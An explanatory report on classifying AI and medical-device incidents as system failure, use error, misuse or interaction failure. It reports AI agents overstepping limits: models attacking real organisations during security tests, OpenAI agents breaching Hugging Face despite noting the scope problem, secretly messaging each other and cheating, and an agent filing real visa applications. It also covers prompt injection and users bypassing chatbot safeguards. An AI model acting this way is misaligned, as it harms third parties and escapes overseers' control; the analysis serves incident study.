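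Permissions are harder to judge because a person usually grants them. Permission to delete a database is not an instruction to delete it. If an engineer asks an agent to clear the test database and it also erases the live one, the agent has failed, no matter how carelessly someone set its permissions. But if the engineer had mislabelled the live database as "test", the agent did what it was told and the fault lies in the configuration.

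Investigators can sometimes separate the two by rerunning the case with one thing changed. Anthropic did this after its models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents more to the test setup than to the model's behaviour, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

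By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. In September Anthropic explained why it no longer held to the July verdict. Researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

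The vague instructions therefore explain more of Opus 4.7's behavior than of Mythos 5's. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements that they were in a simulation.

Another test weakens the case for blaming the misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. But, as with Replit's separated databases, the fact that a safeguard would have prevented the incidents does not show what caused them.

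### A manipulated model or a faulty one

In a prompt injection such as EchoLeak, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The attack is misuse. Whether the system also failed depends on what it was supposed to withstand. An assistant that reads incoming mail will receive mail from strangers, so it is supposed to ignore their commands. If it follows them, the coder should record a system failure and list the attack as a cause.

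The answer changes if the attacker steals an administrator's password and gives the same commands from the administrator's account. The assistant is then obeying the account it should obey, so the event is misuse alone unless the commands break one of the developer's own rules.

The assistant acted on a stranger's instructions, even if, as its maker may object, no filter stops every attack. That objection is relevant to whether the maker is to blame. Coders who combine collections need to check how each one treats these cases, because under the American agencies' definition of a control incident, an agent that follows an attacker counts as instructed.

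### A rare error or a defect

Developers warn that their models make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, says on its help pages that Claude can write things that "look correct but are very mistaken", and advises users to check any high-stakes advice. Such a warning matters when a coder considers whether a user relied too much on the system. But a wrong answer is still wrong despite the warning, which gives no error rate for judging the product.

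An AI system that makes an error has failed in that incident, even if some errors are expected. For example, a transcription program has failed if it records a drug habit that the patient never mentioned. Deciding whether the program is defective requires an error rate, because a defect is judged over many uses. Suppose the maker promises at most one invented statement in 10,000 notes, and a hospital produces 50,000 notes. The hospital should then expect up to about five invented statements. If it finds 20, the program is almost certainly worse than promised, because independent errors at the promised rate would produce that many less than one time in a million. Even five could point to a defect if they all concerned patients with the same accent.

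If the maker has not promised a failure rate, investigators can try to reproduce the failure. Anthropic built a security exercise that resembled its own incidents and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Those rates are far too high for the behavior to be a rare error, but they apply to an unusual situation that the researchers chose because models had already gone wrong in it. Anthropic is unsure how well simulation results carry over to real systems.

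Comparing the system with other products also helps. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its security tests, at rates of 8 to 14%, which it considers a lower bound. Cheating at that rate is normal for such models, so people who run these tests should plan for it, but it still breaks the rules of the test.

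### The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a given piece of software. The breach had no ordinary user, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, thought "rogue" was the wrong word for the agent. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent had basically cheated. OpenAI (2026) at first similarly described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Its later technical report called their actions an unintended byproduct of trying to solve it.

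A system can fail without any hostile aim. Woodward is right that nothing here requires a rebellious machine, but the agents did more than they were asked to do. OpenAI had asked them to attack the software in the exercise and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work, so a coder should not count those attacks as failures. Hugging Face, however, was not part of the exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", but the agents continued. Other agents declined to take part, which suggests that these agents could have stopped.

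OpenAI's account contains causes from all of Ezell and colleagues' groups. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complex forms of cheating became more common and training reinforced them, which is a system factor. The context included tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and took on one another's goals. Going ahead with an attack after noting that it might be out of scope looks like a decision-making error, to the extent that the reasoning trace can be trusted.

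The operators also made mistakes. A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing without understanding the wider problem. It also left the test without the monitors it used on much of its other work. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

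The strongest evidence for blaming the setup comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. Giving a model the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public product could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the configuration did not change what the agents were supposed to do, and OpenAI had removed the safeguards specifically to see what the models could do without them.

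On this evidence, the main category is system failure, because the models departed from their task and went outside the limits of the test. The missing monitors and the slow response belong in the record as contributing factors. The decision on 27 June may also have been a use error, depending on what the alert showed the people who received it.

### The visa applications

The visa form case looks similar, but there is much less public evidence about it. Anthropic's model filed 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, when its practice form would not load, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

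Anthropic does not name the agencies in its account, but the case fits one of its categories, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". The model therefore failed by Anthropic's own standard. It also seems to have departed from its instructions, since its task was to fill out a practice copy.

*AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the New York Times describing the agents as "acting on their own". That is fair if it means that nobody told them to file real applications, but it leaves out that Anthropic had given a model a form to complete, a practice site that did not work and a connection to the live site. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

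In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the broken practice site is a contextual factor. The model made an error of understanding if it mistook the live site for another practice copy, and an error of decision-making if it recognised the real site and submitted the form anyway. Applications may have risen from one to 19 because the model became more likely to submit real forms, or because the practice site failed more often in August. To tell which, a coder would need to know in how many runs the practice site was broken and how many of those runs ended in a real application.

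"System failure" is the best label for now, with the broken site and the open connection as contributing factors. The exact wording of the prompt could change that. If the operators told the model only to complete the form and gave it the live address as an alternative, the model followed its instructions and the operators made the error. Anthropic's reversal over its security exercises is a good reason to keep the label provisional until someone outside the company has seen the prompt and the logs.

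## Telling use error from deliberate misuse

After comparing the system's behaviour with the relevant standard, the coder examines what the person did. With only a log, the coder may be unable to tell the nurse's typing error from the clerk's false weight. Medical device regulators and manufacturers have worked on this distinction for years, and their definitions are much finer than the "human error" option on the OECD's form.

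### From "user error" to "use error"

Device engineers used to speak of "user error", which blames the user before anyone has looked for a cause. "Use error" means that something went wrong during use and leaves the cause open. Newman (2019), a usability engineering manager at the firm BlackHägen Design, writes that a maker must treat a use error as a defect, like a failed component or a software anomaly. On this view, engineers should ask why a use error happened, just as they would ask why a part broke.

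The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists conditions that lead people to make errors. A device may require better eyesight or more knowledge than its users have, or it may work differently from similar devices they know. For example, an electronic dial may turn the opposite way from the mechanical dials it replaced. Someone who turns it the wrong way has made an error that many other people would also make, and retraining that person does not change the dial. The FDA considers design changes usually more effective than new labels or training, because a label may be out of reach when someone needs it and training depends on memory.

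### The definitions

The main international standard is IEC 62366-1. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020) divides all use into normal and abnormal use. Normal use includes both correct use and use errors, so a nurse who mistypes a weight is still using the program normally. According to MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62366 Usability Engineering Guide*, the standard defines a use error as a "user action or lack of user action" that leads to a different result from what the maker intended or the user expected.

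Abnormal use has to meet three conditions:

1. The act or omission is conscious and deliberate.
2. It runs counter to normal use or violates it.
3. It lies "beyond any further reasonable means" by which the maker could control the risk through the user interface.

The standard's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information.

The third condition is odd, and the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, calls the reason for it a "secret of the standards committees". The standard is meant to tell makers which risks to design against, which is probably why it classifies acts partly by whether the maker could reasonably have controlled them. Suppose the dosing program could easily have compared the clerk's false weight with the patient's last recorded weight and required an explanation. The maker then had a reasonable control left, so the clerk's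 act doesn't meet the definition of abnormal use, even though the clerk was stealing opioids. A coder has a different purpose, so in an incident record it is better to judge misuse by the person's intent and list the missing check as a contributing factor.

The FDA's text gives little support to the claim in Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* that the FDA reads abnormal use much more narrowly than the IEC does, as abuse or sabotage only. The text covers intentional acts that reflect "violative or reckless use or sabotage", and it contains the same condition as the IEC's about control through the interface.

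The FDA and the IEC differ more over use error. The FDA counts a user's action as use error only if it differs from what the maker expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. Device failure must not be the only cause, and the error must have caused harm or been capable of causing it. The IEC's definition is wider because it requires only a result that differs from what either the maker or the user expected.

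Another standard, ISO 14971, covers risk management for medical devices and adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This includes both accidental and deliberate acts, so one act can have different names under the two standards. The lancet and scalpel examples in the table are from the Johner Institute.

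| Act | IEC 62366-1 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse types 85 for 58 | Use error, within normal use | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Family members share a single-use lancet for blood tests | Abnormal use, if they knew the rule and ignored it | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| A surgeon uses a general-purpose scalpel for experimental microsurgery on the nervous system | Abnormal use | Misuse that the maker could not reasonably foresee |

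ISO 14971 requires makers to analyse the risks of foreseeable misuse whether or not it is deliberate, so the word "misuse" in a maker's risk file does not imply that the user meant to do wrong. The Johner Institute holds that an act counts as reasonably foreseeable after it has happened once. This rule is strict but useful for coders, because it gives a date after which a maker can no longer claim that the act was unforeseeable.

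### Perceiving, understanding and acting

Calling something a use error does not explain why it happened. In the FDA's model of a person using a device, the person perceives information, interprets it, decides what to do and then operates the controls. An error can begin at any of these steps.

The FDA illustrates the analysis with a hand-held blood glucose meter, whose use it divides into seven tasks: inserting a test strip, lancing a finger, applying the blood, waiting, reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. Makers use such a list to predict errors before a product is sold. After an incident, a coder can use it to find the task where events departed from what was expected and ask what failed there. The table applies this method to the hospital's dosing program.

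| What failed | Example | What to look for in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The nurse does not notice that the weight field is set to pounds | Small or faint type, a warning below the edge of the screen, an alarm that the ward's noise drowns out |
| Understanding | The nurse sees "adjusted dose" and assumes an adjustment for weight, when the program means kidney function | Ambiguous terms, or behaviour unlike that of similar programs |
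| Action | The nurse means to type 58 and types 85 | Crowded keys, or no query when a value is unusual |

This method has a weakness because investigators cannot observe what the user was thinking. Someone who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit, for example, may have overlooked the unit or may never have known that two units exist. According to the Johner Institute, the IEC dropped its older classification of errors in 2015, partly because people could not agree on how to apply it.

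It is still worth trying to make the distinction because the fixes differ. Larger type helps someone who overlooked the unit, but not someone who has never heard of the other unit. An early interview with the user may settle the matter, or a simulation in which similar people use the same screen. The FDA recommends such simulations because use errors often surprise analysts. If most of the test users make the same mistake, the user's carelessness is a poor explanation. If the evidence is inconclusive, the coder can record both possibilities.

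Amazon explained the Kiro outage only as "user error". A coder would still want to know whether the operator could see, before starting the agent, which permissions it would inherit. If no screen displayed them, the error began with perception, and telling operators to be more careful would not help much.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, publishes codes for reporting device incidents. The codes separate the observed problem from the investigator's conclusion about its cause. Among the observed problems, a "human-device interface problem" is an act or omission with an unintended result, while a "use of device problem" is a failure to follow the maker's recommendations or accepted practice. The conclusions distinguish an unintended use error from intentional use outside the approved purpose. Separating problem from cause is worth copying for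 AI, since a reporter can usually describe the problem long before anyone knows what the user intended. The free text is the best place to explain whether the error began with perception, understanding or action.

### Heart attacks and a "normal" reading

One home EKG device, sold over the counter, let people record their heart's electrical activity without a doctor. It used AI to recognise several irregular rhythms and reported "normal sinus rhythm" when it found a regular one. It could not detect a heart attack, in which a blocked artery deprives the heart muscle of blood, and its labelling stated this.

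Researchers searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, and found five accounts of people who received the "normal" result during a heart attack. One put off seeking care and believed the delay had probably caused more damage. Two sought care anyway, including one who called an ambulance two minutes after using the device. A fourth may have delayed, and it is unclear whether the fifth did. The maker attributed all five events to use error and pointed to the device's indications for use, the formal statement of what it is for.

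There is little sign of a system failure. As the maker noted, an EKG taken during a heart attack can show a normal sinus rhythm. The device had to classify the rhythm, and it probably did so correctly, though only the recordings could confirm that.

Calling this abnormal use would also be wrong. A person with chest pain who uses a heart monitor is not being reckless or trying to cause harm. Deliberately disregarding safety information would require reading the warning and deciding to ignore it, but the users' comments suggest that they trusted the result.

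By elimination, the maker's classification looks right, and it fits the IEC's definition of use error. People relied on a reading to judge something it could not show, and they did not get the result they expected. The FDA's definition fits less well because it requires the user's action to differ from what the maker expected, and "expected" could mean "instructed" or "predicted". The action differed from what the maker instructed, but the warning on the product's label is evidence that the maker had predicted it.

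The users seem to have perceived the result correctly and operated the device properly, but they misunderstood what the result meant. They took "normal" to mean that they were not having a heart attack, and one wrote that the "device said everything was fine with my heart". To a cardiologist, "normal" here describes the heart's rhythm and rules out very little. The FDA tells makers to consider users' health literacy and their mental and emotional state, which matter a great deal when the user is frightened and has no medical training.

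The maker has a reasonable defence. It stated the limit, the product does detect rhythms that people cannot detect for themselves, and no device can list every illness it might miss. Two of the five people sought care despite the result, so not everyone acted on the reading. It is also impossible to estimate the rate of such errors from five reports without knowing how many people used the device.

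But the same misunderstanding occurred five times, and after the first report the maker could no longer call it unforeseeable. A sentence in the packaging is a weak control for someone deciding whether to call an ambulance. A line directly under the result, stating that it cannot rule out a heart attack, would reach them as they decide. Some users might ignore the line, but adding it would cost the maker little.

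The main category therefore depends on what the result screen showed. If the screen clearly stated the limit beside the word "normal", use error is the fairer category. If the limit appeared only in the labelling, the person could not easily have known what the result left out, and interaction failure is fairer. Either way, the evidence does not support the conclusion that the device played no part.

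### Four meanings of "misuse"

People use "misuse" for at least four things, and only some of them involve wrongdoing.

| Meaning | Example | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack | Misuse |
| Breach of terms | Someone gets around a safeguard that the terms forbid bypassing | Misuse, if the person knew of the rule |
| Use outside the indication | Someone consults a rhythm monitor about a heart attack | Misuse only if deliberate, otherwise use error or interaction failure |
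| Overreliance | A doctor approves two hundred doses without looking at them | Not misuse |

Malicious use is the clearest case, but identifying it settles only the person's part in an incident. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned. The shooter's purpose was malicious whatever the court decides, but a coder would still have to check whether the chatbot gave answers that its developer's rules forbade.

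Using a product outside its indication can even be good practice. The Johner Institute describes doctors who knowingly use a product on patients it was not approved for, because withholding it would be riskier. This counts as misuse here because the doctor deliberately departs from the stated purpose, but the label does not imply that the doctor acted wrongly.

The fourth meaning of "misuse" comes from research on automation. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses the word for relying on automation too much, "disuse" for neglecting useful automation, and "abuse" for designers and managers automating work without regard for the people doing it. These terms are still in use, so anyone who combines studies has to check which meaning each study adopted. Otherwise, a tired doctor who trusted a program too much would be classified with the clerk who stole opioids.

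### Systems without an indication for use

All of these definitions depend on a written statement of what the product is for. The home EKG had an indication for use, so it was possible to say that detecting heart attacks fell outside it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such statement, and people ask it almost anything.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often together with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Like the EKG user, he says that a machine's answer kept him from seeking help. But the EKG's output was probably correct and the user read too much into it, whereas the pastor alleges that the advice itself was wrong. If he is right, the coder should start with system failure, and it is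 hard to identify any error in his use beyond believing the answer.

When a product has no formal indication, the device standards suggest where to look for its intended use. ISO 14971 takes it from the specifications, instructions and information that the maker provides. For a chatbot, that would include its advertising and the developer's published account of how it should behave. The developer's instructions to the model also count, because they show which conversations the developer prepared it for. Evidence of foreseeable use comes instead from what people do with the product and what the developer knew about that.

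### The misuse defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, was a substantial factor in his death.

OpenAI denies this. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it argued that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint used selective portions of his chats that needed more context.

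OpenAI also argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The wording comes from a press report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* (2025). Defendants often plead alternatives to keep their options open, so a coder needs to treat each alternative as a separate claim with its own evidence.

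"Unforeseeable" is the weakest of them. The complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". It also describes a May 2024 instruction that required the model, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, to listen sympathetically and stay in the conversation without changing the subject. If that description is accurate, OpenAI foresaw such conversations, since it wrote an instruction for them, and they were not an unintended use either.

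Calling the use "unauthorised" is a stronger claim. OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the company says Adam did so, as reported in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The chat transcripts could help decide between these two accounts. A coder would need to see what Adam did to get around a safeguard, whether he understood that he was breaking a rule, and how the chatbot responded.

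Even if he knowingly bypassed a safeguard, that would not make his use abnormal in the IEC's sense if OpenAI had reasonable controls left. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no safeguard ever ended the conversations, although the company did cut off requests that infringed copyright. OpenAI might answer that cutting off a person in crisis is also dangerous, and that directing him to help was the better control. The count of more than 100 referrals is relevant to that argument, but it leaves out what the chatbot wrote between them.

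In any case, a coder should assess the system's conduct first. The May 2024 instruction also required the model to "not encourage or enable self-harm", and the complaint alleges that it did both. If the full transcripts confirm this, the model departed from its developer's instructions, and the main category is system failure whether or not the user broke a rule. The family also argues that the instructions contradicted each other, which would make them a contributing factor. On the public evidence so far, a careful coder should record the main cause as undetermined and name the transcripts as the missing evidence. OpenAI first filed them under seal, but in December 2025 it reported that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed.

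The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), including the Raine case (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In the latest reported step, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed new suits against the company in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence by early December.

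The family relies on California's rules for defective products, but it is an open question whether ChatGPT is a product, since OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service". According to the complaint, one test under those rules compares a product's safety with what ordinary consumers expect, and it covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Under that test, as under ISO 14971, a maker can still be responsible for a use it did not intend.

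### Whether terms of service can define the intended use

A developer whose system has no indication for use can cite its terms of service instead. This has some merit, because terms are public and dated, and a developer needs some way to forbid conduct that no filter reliably stops. A person who has read a rule and then works to evade it has acted deliberately, and it would be strange to ignore that.

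Still, terms of use differ from an indication for use, which states what a product is for. The device standards also pair an indication with a duty to design against foreseeable errors. Terms mostly list what users may not do, and the developer writes them alone. Few users read them. If any breach counted as misuse, a developer could reclassify most harm as misuse by adding a clause, such as a ban on harmful use.

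According to the press report on its defence, OpenAI also argued that its FAQ page warns users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it independently. People often ask medical questions because they lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Failing to check an answer may be overreliance, but even with the warning it is not misuse, because the user is not deliberately breaking a rule.

A coder can therefore use the terms as evidence that a rule existed on the day of the incident. A finding of misuse also requires that the person knew of the rule and meant to break it. If the product invited the conduct, the coder should record that as a contributing factor. For example, if a chatbot offers to continue a conversation that its terms prohibit, the user has good reason to think the conversation is allowed.

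## Recognising a failure of interaction

A coder may check the system and the person and find that both did what they were supposed to do. Safety engineers encountered this situation long before AI agents existed.

### Harm without a faulty part

When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement set off brief false signals. Such noise was normal, so the legs had not malfunctioned. The onboard software treated the signals as proof of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early, so the craft crashed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the loss in *Engineering a Safer World* to explain component interaction accidents, in which parts that each meet their own requirements cause harm together.

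Leveson counts a part as having failed only if it does not perform the function its requirements define. By this definition, car brakes have not failed if the driver presses them too late to avoid a crash. More reliable parts would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, because its designers had not allowed for the effect of the legs on the software.

The parts in an interaction failure can include people. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to check them but, as was common practice, had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were closed.

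Leveson argues that the people who designed, scheduled and operated the ship each acted reliably on the information they had. That is fair to the captain but too generous to the crew member who overslept. Still, his oversleeping doesn't explain why the captain could sail without knowing about it.

This approach is harder to apply to AI. As Leveson notes, something with no stated or assumed requirements cannot fail. General-purpose models have few written requirements, so a developer could present almost any bad answer as an unlucky interaction between parts that had not failed. This is one reason to test the system first.

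### How people lose track of a system

In an automation surprise, a system behaves as designed but not as its operator expected. The dosing program that switches to children's doses when a record lacks a date of birth could surprise a nurse this way. The chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* in *Engineering a Safer World* argues that the real difficulty with highly automated aircraft is how the aircraft, its displays and the demands on pilots fit together, although people have blamed most of the accidents on human error. Unlike pilots, most people who hand a task to an AI agent have not trained for the system they are using.

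A person can also lose awareness of what a system is doing, as the ferry's captain did. Wang and colleagues describe someone who asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

Overreliance often develops because a system works well. Wang and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that as an automated system performs better, the person who must eventually take over becomes less prepared to do so. One Tesla driver had used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a tractor-trailer. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

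Overreliance alone does not make an incident an interaction failure. The driver had 13 warnings and could have taken over, so a coder could hardly attribute his inattention to missing information. An interaction failure is more plausible when the person had no practical way to tell when to stop trusting the system.

### When approval becomes routine

Many organisations rely on a person to approve what an AI system produces. Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error.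 On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty AI-drafted patient messages. One misspelt a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. The article reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

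In a real case, a coder would start with the system, because the drafts were wrong. But 19 of the 20 physicians let at least one error through, so individual carelessness poorly explains their role in the failure. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The study was small, and every physician worked from AI drafts, so it cannot show how many would have missed the same emergencies without them.

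Raj Ratwani directs a human factors centre at MedStar Health, one of the organisations behind the study. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he says that physicians miss such errors 75% of the time. That figure matches the study's result for the child's case but is higher than its average. He concludes that people are "generally not very good at these vigilance-type tasks". He also warns that staff may not connect a safety problem with the AI behind it, so a hospital could record a missed error in a draft as an ordinary human mistake.

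Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. That could explain the missed emergencies, but not the misspelt medicine. How often errors occur may matter too, since people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to keep looking.

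An approval in the log does not show that the person had a realistic chance of catching the problem. The coder should find out how many approvals that person was handling, how often earlier ones had needed correction, and how much time they had for each. Approval steps can also fail without anyone becoming careless. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one action that matters, or the agent may inherit the intended approver's authority.

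### Twelve ways an interaction can fail

In 2026 Wang and colleagues published a classification of these breakdowns. They started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AIID. To find the ones about agents, they searched for 98 agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". The search found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

They then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 records. Of these, 135 did not concern a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They analysed the remaining 695 incidents.

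Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those it should have found. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of categories.

The classification adapts three stages from 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction by Amershi and colleagues: during interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. Within these stages, Wang and colleagues derived 12 "failure modes" from the incidents. They began with 200 incidents chosen at random, revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds, and then measured how well two coders agreed.

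They also coded how autonomous the agent was in each incident. Autonomy was low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) and high if the agent took the lead (242 incidents).

| Stage | Failure mode | Definition | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 | 25 |
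| During interaction | Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
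| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone recognises the problem, but trying to stop the agent or hand over to a person does not restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
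| When wrong | No effective repair | People cannot undo the action, correct the result or obtain a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | With repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 54 | 49 | 5 |

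One incident can involve several modes, so the counts are not shares of a whole. They add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 modes per incident.

High- and low-autonomy incidents differ most in whether people had a real chance to intervene in time. They had no such chance in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until someone acts on it. The exceptions are outputs that reach their audience at once, as when Apple's AI summary of news alerts notified users that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played. An agent, however, can act without waiting for anyone. At one financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

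However, part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The low-autonomy category requires a person to take part in every step, and that person will usually get a chance to object.

Unhealthy dependency shows the opposite pattern, with 49 incidents at low autonomy and 5 at high. Most involve conversation, which can create an attachment on its own. In one case, a 14-year-old boy became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion over ten months and grew isolated from his family and friends before he died by suicide. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled the attachment. At high autonomy, a person who depends on the system may stop supervising it, as the Tesla driver did.

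Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these differences. The high-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, so the comparison also reflects newer products and changes in what journalists chose to report.

The central argument is that the deployment configuration, as well as the model, determines what a person can know, see, stop and undo. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, the same request would have produced a list. The argument is convincing for such cases, although it rests on comparing different incidents rather than running one task under two configurations.

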